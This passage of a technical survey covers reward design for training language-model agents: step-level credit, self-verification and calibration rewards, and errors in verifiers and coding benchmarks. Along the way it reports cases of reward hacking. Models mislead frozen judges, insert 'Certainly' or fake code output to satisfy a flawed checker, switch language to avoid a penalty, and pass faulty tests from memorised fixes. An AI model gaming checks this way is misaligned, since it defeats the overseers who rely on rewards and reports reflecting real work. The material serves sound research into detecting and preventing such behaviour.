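Both attempts fail, so GRPO would get no training signal from them. ProCredit compares them in two ways and adds the results. It compares their total scores as GRPO does, which gives −1 to the first attempt and +1 to the second. It also takes each turn's value in the last column of the table and subtracts the average over all six turns, 0.139. The four turns of the second attempt get advantages of +1.19, +1.19, +1.03 and +0.86, and both turns of the first get −1.14.

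Reading the list gets as much credit as moving the alarm because the same progress follows both. This is reasonable, since the agent may need the list to find the alarm. The +0.86 for declaring the task complete is harder to justify, because the Work alarm is still on. The agent receives it because dividing by the standard deviation gives the better of two failures a full +1, however small the difference between them. The ranking comes from checks that the agent's claims can't change, but a bad turn can still receive credit for the good turns around it.

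A success always scores at least 1 more than a failure, whatever the size of the progress reward, because only a success passes every check. Ma and colleagues prove that if some policy always completes a task, the policies with the highest average score are exactly those that always succeed. This guarantee does not cover tasks that no policy can complete reliably. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.15, while one that never succeeds but always passes 90% of the checks averages 0.45. Potential-based shaping would avoid this by cancelling the progress reward at the end of the attempt, but then all failed attempts would again have the same total score.

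The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. The third column gives the best result among four methods that use only outcomes.

| Model | GRPO | Best outcome-only method | GRPO with final progress added | ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.3 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.0 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

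Adding final progress to an attempt's score gave no consistent benefit, so most of ProCredit's gain seems to come from crediting the right turns. The gain shrinks with larger models, which fail less often, so partial progress has less to add. ProCredit also had the highest completion rate with every model on a harder set of 417 tasks, leading by 3.9 points with the smallest model. On ToolSandbox, another tool-use environment, it beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points, but the test set has only 21 tasks, so the difference is less than one task.

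Discounting later rewards with a factor of 0.95 lowered ProCredit's performance by about 10 points with the 9B model and 13 with the largest. Each extra turn reduced the credit for the turns before it, so the agents learned to stop too soon on tasks that required many turns.

ProCredit needs access to the state of the environment after every turn and several checks that can pass separately. A test suite for a program could provide this, but an answer key for a mathematics problem can't, because only the final answer can be checked. Even on AppWorld, when every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed in progress in only 55% of groups with the 4B model and 39% with the 9B model. An agent may also need ten turns of searching before it passes its first check, and the checks don't show which of those turns were useful.

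### Asking a separate model about each step

A separate model can judge those turns. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a commercial model called Jev 1.13, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Their method, DM-PRM, sends it the task and a log of the agent's actions and observations, and asks of each step whether it made progress. The log ends with the outcome of the attempt. The credit for a step is

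credit = (probability of yes − group mean) / group standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover every step of every attempt at the task. The standard deviation has a minimum of 0.1, so that tiny differences don't become large credits. DM-PRM multiplies the credit by a weight and adds it to the advantage from GRPO or a similar method.

This ties the scores to the outcome much more loosely than FAULT does. Suppose half the attempts succeed, so GRPO gives each failed attempt an advantage of −1. A step in a failed attempt that gets a probability of 0.9, in a group with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25, has a credit of +2. With a weight of 1, which Fan and colleagues use on ALFWorld, the step's total advantage is +1, so training reinforces it even though the attempt failed. That is the right result if the step was useful, but if the model was wrong about it, the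 verifier's −1 isn't enough to correct the mistake.

On WebShop, this can go wrong even when the individual judgements are sensible. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying gets low scores while searching gets high ones. Comparing all steps together would therefore teach the agent to browse and never buy. Fan and colleagues noticed this from the average score for each kind of action before the first update. For WebShop, they compared purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches, and lowered the weight to 0.3. They acknowledge that the credit is a separate objective and can change what the agent finally learns to do.

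With Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding this credit to GRPO raised ALFWorld success from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms like those used in training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones. GiGPO reached 86.3% and 86.6% in the same two settings. On WebShop, the credit raised GRPO's success from 59.1% to 72.2%. The ALFWorld figures are averages over three runs, all of which showed a gain over GRPO. DM-PRM also improved GiGPO's overall success on both benchmarks, but success on ALFWorld's two-object tasks fell by 13 points.

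These gains suggest that an agent doesn't need to diagnose itself to benefit from credit for individual steps. In new rooms, DM-PRM beat GRPO by 29.2 points without preparatory fine-tuning. FAULT's smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat GRPO by 25.4 points, a margin that includes the benefit of its preparatory fine-tuning. The experiments used different models and step limits, so DM-PRM's larger margin doesn't show that it is better than FAULT.

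DM-PRM needs the outside model throughout training, whereas FAULT needs GPT-5.6 Sol only at the start. Scoring cost less than $20 per run and took under 2% of the training time, but training stops if the service becomes unavailable. Fan and colleagues also don't know what data Jev was trained on. Each environment needs its own question, and WebShop also needed a hand-made classification of actions.

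A fixed outside model can still be reward-hacked, since models trained on RLME's reward learned to mislead frozen judges. DM-PRM's judge has some protection because it is given what the agent did and what happened next, not the agent's account of its reasoning, so the agent has to act differently to get a better score.

### Trusting a step judge according to its record

A step judge can also learn from outcomes. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, train a second network, called a critic, to predict the agent's chance of success after each step. Their method, SCALE, bases a step's credit on how much it and the steps after it change that prediction. If an action lowers the predicted chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, that drop contributes −0.3 to the action's credit.

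SCALE also measures how accurate the critic has been and weights its credit accordingly. One measure compares the critic's squared error with that of always predicting the average success rate. If half the attempts succeed, always predicting the average has an error of 0.25. A critic with an error of 0.15 reduces this by 40% and scores 0.4. The other measure is the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic's predictions explain. SCALE multiplies the two, so if both are 0.4, the credit gets a weight of 0.16. A critic that does no better than the average gets no weight, and training falls back on its usual estimate of future reward.

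The reported gains are modest, up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate across five benchmarks, and the critic requires extra training. But the weighting rule doesn't depend on where the predictions come from. If an agent expressed its self-evaluations as probabilities of success, they could be tested the same way, and would then affect training only to the extent that they had matched past outcomes.

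## Training agents to judge accurately

SCALE limits the damage a poor judge can do by giving it less weight. Training can also improve the judge by rewarding judgements that match the verified outcome. The external verifier then scores both an agent's answer and the agent's judgement of it, so the agent loses reward for calling a wrong answer right.

Training favours accurate scores when the reward depends on whether a score matches the answer key, whereas the bonus in SEPO tends to favour inflated scores.

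### Scoring the critique with the answer key

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this idea RISE. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution scores 1 if its final answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if it has no boxed final answer.

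Some of these solutions then go back to the same model in a new prompt, which lists the three possible scores and asks which one the solution should get. Suppose a solution gives 129 as the number of three-digit multiples of 7, when the answer is 128. A critique that scores it −0.5 earns 1 because that matches the score based on the key, while a critique that scores it 1 earns −0.5. This training needs no extra labeling, because every solution has already been scored against the key.

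The solutions used to train a model to judge its own work have to come from the current version of that model. When Liu, Liang and colleagues took them from an earlier training run instead, the model solved problems about as well but judged its own solutions much less accurately. A model's mistakes change during training, so learning to judge old mistakes prepares it less well for judging new ones.

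RISE needs a second round of generation to produce critiques. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model write its solution and a verdict in one response, which receives a single reward.

| | Model says "Correct" | Model says "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

Under this reward, a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one, but an honest verdict doesn't always earn the most. If the answer is right with probability p, saying "Correct" earns p on average, and saying "Incorrect" earns 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.25p. "Correct" therefore earns more whenever p is above one third. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the model earns more on average by saying "Correct", even though 60% of such verdicts will be false.

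The verdict also provides a training signal when all the model's answers are wrong. If one response in a group of four correctly labels its own answer as wrong, the rewards are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into an advantage of +1.73 for that response and −0.58 for each of the others. Unlike SEPO's ratings, this difference comes from the answer key. However, the advantage applies to the whole response, so training reinforces the wrong solution along with the correct verdict.

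Pan and colleagues found that the model at first called nearly all its answers correct. Its reward for judging still rose because its answers were improving. The model started to learn which answers were wrong only when that improvement slowed.

### How often models accept their own wrong answers

The table shows average results over five sets of mathematics problems. The last column is a baseline calculated from the solving rates. It gives the accuracy of a judge that reads no solutions and returns the same verdict throughout each set, "right" if the model usually solves the problems in that set and "wrong" if it usually fails.

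| Model | Training | Problems solved | Own answers judged correctly | Best fixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Answers only | 24.0% | 26.8% | 78.1% |
| | RISE | 24.4% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| | FABSVer | 26.6% | 79.8% | 76.1% |
| 3B | Answers only | 32.5% | 35.8% | 73.2% |
| | RISE | 33.5% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| | FABSVer | 33.9% | 77.0% | 73.1% |
| 7B | Answers only | 41.7% | 46.6% | 68.6% |
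| | RISE | 42.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| | FABSVer | 44.1% | 73.7% | 68.1% |

Models trained only on answers judge solutions about as accurately as they solve problems, as they would if they approved nearly everything. RISE greatly improves judging accuracy, but only to about the level of the fixed verdicts. Much of what the model learned may be that it usually fails on hard problems. This is useful, but it doesn't help the model pick out the one good solution among several bad ones.

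On some tests, the 7B model judged its own answers more accurately than it would have by giving the same verdict every time. On MATH500, it judged 83.8% of them correctly, compared with 74.8% for always saying "right". But on MinervaMath it judged only 48.6% correctly, below the 65.4% for always saying "wrong".

Neither study gives the share of wrong answers that a model accepts, but its range can be calculated from the other figures. The 7B model trained only on answers solved 12.1% of AIME 2024 and judged 21.7% of its answers correctly. If all the correct judgements were of wrong answers, it rejected 25% of its wrong answers (21.7 of every 87.9). If it instead approved every right answer, it rejected 11% of the wrong ones. It therefore failed to reject between 75% and 89% of its wrong answers. The next table gives the same calculation for the other models.

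| Model | Before training | Answers only | RISE | FABSVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 78% | 95–97% | 12–15% | 4–9% |
| 3B | 86–88% | 86–93% | 6–15% | 9–16% |
| 7B | 53–55% | 75–89% | 14–29% | 0–16% |

These figures hold only if each model judged the same answers that determined its solving rate. They also count a badly formatted verdict as a failure to reject, which probably makes the untrained models look worse than they are. Even so, the drop after training on judgements is probably too large for formatting alone to explain. Training on answers alone seems to have made the 7B model more likely to accept its own wrong answers as correct.

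AIME is also the test that most favours judges that tend to mark answers wrong. All six models trained to judge did worse on it than a judge that marks every answer wrong would have, although the best came within half a point.

The reported comparison between RISE and FABSVer is not fully controlled. Pan and colleagues copied RISE's figures from its paper, trained FABSVer for 16 passes through the data instead of 12, and first fine-tuned their two smaller models on 5,000 correct responses from the 7B model's training. Every four passes, they also reset the reference model, an earlier copy of the model that training discourages it from drifting too far from. Without the resets, FABSVer's judging accuracy was still higher than RISE's for the 1.5B and 7B models, but lower for the 3B model (70.8% against 74.3%). FABSVer's clearest advantage is its shorter training time, which was 51% to 71% of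 RISE's.

### Practising only on judgements

RISE improved problem solving by at most 1.2 points, so learning to judge did little to improve the answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained a model only to judge its own solutions and gave it no reward for solving problems.

At each step, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the procedure uses the answer key to label each one right or wrong. It discards malformed and overlong solutions, along with any problem on which every solution was wrong. It then selects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from many different problems.

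Balancing the sample removes an easy way to earn the reward. If the model solves 90% of its training problems, a judge that labels every answer "right" would be correct 90% of the time on an unbalanced sample, but only half the time on a balanced one. RISE has no balancing step, and FABSVer can't have one, because the model judges every answer it writes.

Balancing has a drawback when right answers are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. In a balanced sample, 80% of the answers it accepts are right. If only 5% of the answers are right, it accepts 4 right answers and 19 wrong ones out of every 100, so 17% of the accepted answers are right.

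Chen and colleagues trained three instruction-following Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps on DAPO's math problems. The table gives their average accuracy on six tests and their average response length. "Alternating" training switches between phases of solving and judging.

| Model | Solving only | Judging only | Alternating | Tokens, solving only | Tokens, judging only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
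| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Surprisingly, a model can match ordinary training without ever being rewarded for right answers. Chen and colleagues propose that a model that can recognise mistakes corrects them while solving. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions and asked the models to continue them. The model trained to judge recovered more often than both the untrained model and the one trained to solve.

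The baseline trained on solving may be weak, though. After that training, their 7B model scored 70.9% on MATH500, while the RISE paper reports 73.8% for the same instruction-following model without further training, although the prompts and sampling settings differed. With majority voting, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% on MATH500 before training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on judging. Training on solving added only two points there, so matching it is less impressive than the headline comparison suggests. The 7B model trained only on judging also did much worse on AIME 2025, one of the hardest tests, scoring 11.7% against 18.1% for the 7B model trained on solving.

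The better evidence about judging ability comes from tests on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training on judgements raised the 1.5B model's accuracy in judging these from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training on solving left it almost unchanged at 46.0%. The 7B model showed little difference between the two methods, reaching 69.5% after training on judgements and 68.8% after training on solving.

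### A false bug report

In a team, one agent can judge another's work, and a shared reward can then praise a bad judgement. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MarsRL*, describe a case with three agents. A solver writes a solution, a checker looks for errors, and a corrector revises the solution if the checker reports one. (MarsRL's name for the checker is "Verifier", but it is a language model that can be wrong, and the external verifier is still the answer key.)

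| Agent | What it does | Shared reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Gives the right answer | Positive | Positive |
| Checker | Reports an error that isn't there | Positive | Negative |
| Corrector | Gives the right answer anyway | Positive | Positive |

When agents share a reward, the checker earns credit for a false alarm if the corrector ignores it or happens to recover. MarsRL instead compares each agent's own output with the answer key. The solver and corrector earn a positive reward for a right answer, and the checker earns one for a right verdict. The checker is therefore rewarded for catching a real error even if the corrector fails to fix it.

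In MarsRL, each agent's output can be scored using the answer key, so unlike SEPO, it doesn't need ratings to give agents different rewards. It also doesn't divide a fixed total reward among the agents, so an agent can't gain by making another look worse.

Each agent after the solver takes two outputs from the agent before it and writes eight responses to each, so GRPO compares eight reports on the same solution instead of reports on solutions of different difficulty. Liu, Du and colleagues got the best results by giving the checker mostly wrong solutions and the corrector mostly accurate error reports. In their tests, this checker detected errors more accurately than one trained on a balanced or random sample, even though training on mostly wrong solutions might be expected to make it report errors everywhere.

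They trained one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, in all three roles. The table gives accuracy for the solver alone and for the full team.

| Training | AIME 2025, solver | AIME 2025, team | BeyondAIME, solver | BeyondAIME, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Solver only | 89.5% | 90.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Checker and corrector only | 90.4% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
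| All three | 91.1% | 93.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

Adding the checker and corrector made the results slightly worse before training but improved them afterwards. The trained pair also improved the answers of solvers that had not trained with them. With DeepSeek V3.1 as the solver, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 86.2% to 91.2%.

Training only the checker and corrector improved the solver more than training the solver did, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly because the model learned to think for longer. Responses in the two trained roles grew from about 5,000 tokens to 30,000, and the solver's grew from 19,000 to 28,000 without direct training.

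No run used a shared reward, so the experiments don't show how much the separate rewards contributed. The false bug report is a good argument for separate rewards, but a shared reward might have done nearly as well once the errors averaged out over many rollouts.

### Paying for honest confidence

A verdict of "right" or "wrong" hides how sure the agent is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a probability instead. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and then its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

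r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

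In the last form, the term (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which rises with p, so a model that states its confidence honestly does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

SEPO's cap always leaves room for a model to give up some correctness for better scores. Here, a model that reports its confidence honestly can't gain that way, because the confidence term depends on the verified outcome and can't rise independently of it. This guarantee applies only once the model has learned to report honest confidence. If it states 0.9 for an answer that is right 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.27. If it states 0.55 for an answer that is right 55% of the time, its average reward is 0.30. Until the overconfidence goes away, training can favour the answer that is less likely to be right.

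The penalty also can't be too large, because a model can always score exactly 0 by writing a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. If the penalty counted double, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success would score 0.4 − 2 × 0.24, or −0.08, on average, so the model would do better by giving up. In general, when the penalty has weight w, an honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected score of p − w × p(1 − p). This rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if w is at most 1. Damani and colleagues use a weight of 1, the largest that meets this condition.

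Penalties without an upper limit fail this test. If a logarithmic score replaced the squared error, the expected reward for an honest attempt would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem would then do better by giving a nonsense answer and reporting zero confidence in it, for a reward of zero. Damani and colleagues note that their result extends to other scoring rules only if they are bounded.

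The reward also rises slowly as the agent improves on hard problems. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to an ordinary correctness reward, but only 0.0075 to p².

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

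| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Answers only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence much better calibrated and lowered accuracy by at most one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained only on answers to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that reasoning.

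Calibration error, like judging accuracy, can make a judge look better than it is. A model that stated 62% confidence for every HotpotQA question would have almost no calibration error, but it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its average squared error would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the model trained with RLCR and 0.37 for the one trained only on answers. The RLCR model therefore learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, but much of its gain came from learning its overall success rate. Given one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, while the model trained only on answers did no better than chance.

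When the training data was mathematics instead, RLCR matched ordinary training on accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate confidence model reached the same calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so training one model to both answer and rate its confidence doesn't always produce the best judge.

This kind of reward could also supply part of what SEPO lacks. After reading the Thinker's message, the Solver could state the chance that the pair will succeed, and the calibration penalty could score that prediction. An answer key can be used to check the prediction, unlike a claim that the Thinker deserves two thirds of the credit. The Solver would gain nothing by predicting failure and then causing it, because the reward for an honest prediction rises with the chance of success. It is unclear whether such predictions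 would be precise enough to credit individual messages.

### Proofs, which have no answer key

All the methods so far need a final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and assess mathematical proofs, where the reasoning itself has to be right. They replaced the answer key with a grader, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

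The grader was trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. MarsRL's checker has the same loophole, because the answer key can show only that a solution is wrong, not that the reported error exists. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole in their grader by adding a second model, which rates whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score, and multiplying the grader's reward by its rating. The average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the second model also supplied these ratings.

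The proof-writing model then had to assess its own work. Without special training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. During training it wrote a proof followed by a self-assessment in the grader's format, and earned

r = 0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (rating of the self-assessment)

if the format was correct, and nothing otherwise. The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the grader's score. The table assumes that the written assessment gets full marks.

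| Grader's score for the proof | Model gives itself 1 | Model gives itself 0.5 | Model gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns a reward of 0.24 and denying it earns nothing, but an honest self-assessment never lifts a flawed proof's reward above a better proof's. The weights also avoid FABSVer's bias. If a proof is either perfect or worthless and has a chance p of being perfect, claiming a score of 1 earns p on average and claiming a score of 0 earns 0.24 + 0.52p. Claiming a 1 therefore earns more exactly when p is above one half.

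This method depends on the grader, which is a model and can be fooled. Models in other experiments learned to mislead fixed judges, so rewarding agreement with a grader could teach the writer to share the grader's mistakes. To guard against this, Shao and colleagues kept improving the grader on new proofs. They ran it many times on each proof and had the second model check the faults it reported. A proof got a low score only if the second model confirmed enough of the reports giving that score, and full marks only if no run found a genuine fault. This procedure replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training. They say that its scores agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but give no figures.

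Human experts marked the final competition proofs, which makes these results stronger evidence. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a large search that generated and graded many proofs for each problem. When it did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. The whole system works well on such problems, but no experiment tested it without the self-assessment reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

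### Whether accurate judgement carries over

Training judges on checkable tasks is appealing because they might then be able to judge tasks that no program can check. The evidence so far only partly supports this.

RLCR has the best evidence of transfer. After training on HotpotQA, the model was better calibrated on trivia, science and mathematics questions than the same model trained only on answers. But those questions also have answer keys, and its calibration error of 0.21 was still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model also gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. The skill of Chen and colleagues' judges transferred to another model's solutions, but these were again for mathematics problems.

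Liu, Liang and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues, both suggest using their trained models to supervise further training on problems without known answers, but neither group tried it. This would be risky because self-rewarding models have collapsed without verified labels, and a judge that had mostly learned how often it fails would be unreliable on a new kind of task.

DeepSeekMath-V2 judges proofs that an answer key can't check, but it learned to do so from experts' scores for proofs, so it isn't an example of transfer from checkable problems. Those scored proofs would make a good test of transfer. A model could learn to judge only solutions to problems with numerical answers, then grade the proofs. Comparing its grades with the experts' scores would show how much of the skill transferred.

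## Errors in the verifier and signs of drift

A rule that makes the verifier's verdict decisive does so even when the verdict is wrong. SEPO's cap stops agents' scores from outweighing a wrong verdict, and a gate withholds all extra credit from a correct answer that the verifier rejects. The seriousness of this problem depends on the kind of mistake.

The table uses the earlier question about three-digit multiples of 7, where the correct answer is 128. It gives GRPO's advantages for four rollouts under three verifiers. One is accurate, one rejects answers with extra words, and one accepts anything within 1% of the correct answer.

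| Answer | Accurate | Rejects extra words | Accepts near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +1 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 128 numbers | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 129 | −1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 138 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

If the correct answer is 128, a verifier that rejects "128 numbers" penalises correct work, but the model can recover the reward by writing the bare number, after which the error no longer matters. A verifier that accepts 129 reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as the right one. Once every rollout lands near 128, all the rewards are equal and training can't teach the model to distinguish 128 from 129.

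Rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one both do more damage on hard problems. If only one rollout is right and the verifier rejects it, the group provides no training signal. If no rollout is right and the verifier accepts the wrong answer 129, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

A verifier's false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. If the errors are random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

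J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.7. The signal is weaker but still favors right answers. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Its accuracy on MATH500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4, so J alone doesn't predict whether training will succeed.

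Errors that depend on what the model writes are more dangerous because the model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. The two accuracy figures in the table are from Gupta and Joshi, who report 85.6% accuracy after training with the exact checker.

| Added error | Result |
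|---|---|
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | A longer delay, then learning resumes |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

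When the checker rejected English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the model added it to otherwise normal working. When the checker rewarded "python", the model wrote code and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

A checker's initial error rate doesn't predict the model's final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the model ended up less accurate, probably because the remaining errors all pushed it in one direction.

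Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In mathematics, letting the rule-based checker outweigh other evaluations therefore mostly means rejecting some right answers, which is usually a milder problem than accepting wrong ones.

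Test suites for programs are more likely to accept wrong work, but even that isn't always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on faulty and repaired tests for short programming tasks in a preregistered experiment. The reward given to wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the average effect on held-out tasks was small. It may be hard for a model to turn a fault in one task's tests into a habit that is rewarded on other tasks.

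### What two audits of coding tests found

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

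The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. For example, one set of tests covered three faults for a problem whose description covered only one, in a mathematical function.

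The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Choosing difficult problems also made the audit more likely to find tests that reject correct code than tests that accept bad code, since accepting bad code makes a problem look easy.

Models could sometimes pass the faulty tests by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the task description did not. Training on such tests would reward models for remembering fixes rather than working them out.

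OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and attempted solutions for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
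| AI agents investigated, then a researcher decided | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers reviewed each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the estimate does not come from a random sample. This audit did look for tests that accept incomplete work. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, while the agents and researcher found it in 4.1%, so models seem to have more trouble noticing it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

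Both benchmarks measure finished models, so the audits don't show how these tests would affect training. But developers who build training tasks from the same kind of project history should expect similar faults.

### Flagging an error without overruling the verifier

The verifier may reject an answer that the agent correctly judges to be right. SEPO's scores can't record that judgment, because they only divide credit between agents. If the agent also gave a separate verdict on correctness, cases where it disagreed with the verifier could be sent to an outside reviewer.

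Suppose agents write 1,000 answers and 640 are right. The verifier rejects all 360 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 64 right ones. If a reviewer picked rejected answers at random, about 15% would be verifier errors. The table shows what happens if the reviewer sees only the rejected answers that an agent approves.

| | Lenient judge | Better-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Approves right answers | 95% | 90% |
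| Approves wrong answers | 80% | 15% |
| Verifier errors flagged | 61 | 58 |
| False alarms | 288 | 54 |
| Flags that are correct | 17% | 52% |

The lenient judge, which resembles a model trained only on answers, is hardly better than random selection. The better-trained judge saves the reviewer a lot of work. But if its approval overrode the verifier's rejections, training would reward 54 wrong answers along with the 58 right ones it recovered. The agents would also have a reason to approve more wrong answers.

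One safeguard, proposed here, is to leave the reward for the flagged attempt unchanged. If the reviewer confirms an error, developers repair the verifier for later attempts only. An agent then gets no immediate benefit from flagging a rejection, and it keeps its reward if it reports that the verifier accepted a bad answer.

Parts of this arrangement have precedents. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a rule-based checker as the main source of reward and has a small language model recheck the answers that the checker rejects. One version uses these rechecks to estimate how often the checker wrongly rejects answers, then corrects the update for that rate. The SWE-bench Pro audit shows that automated flags can be accurate, since reviewers confirmed 70% or 87% of them. However, OpenAI's filter could read the hidden tests, which agents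 in training must not see.

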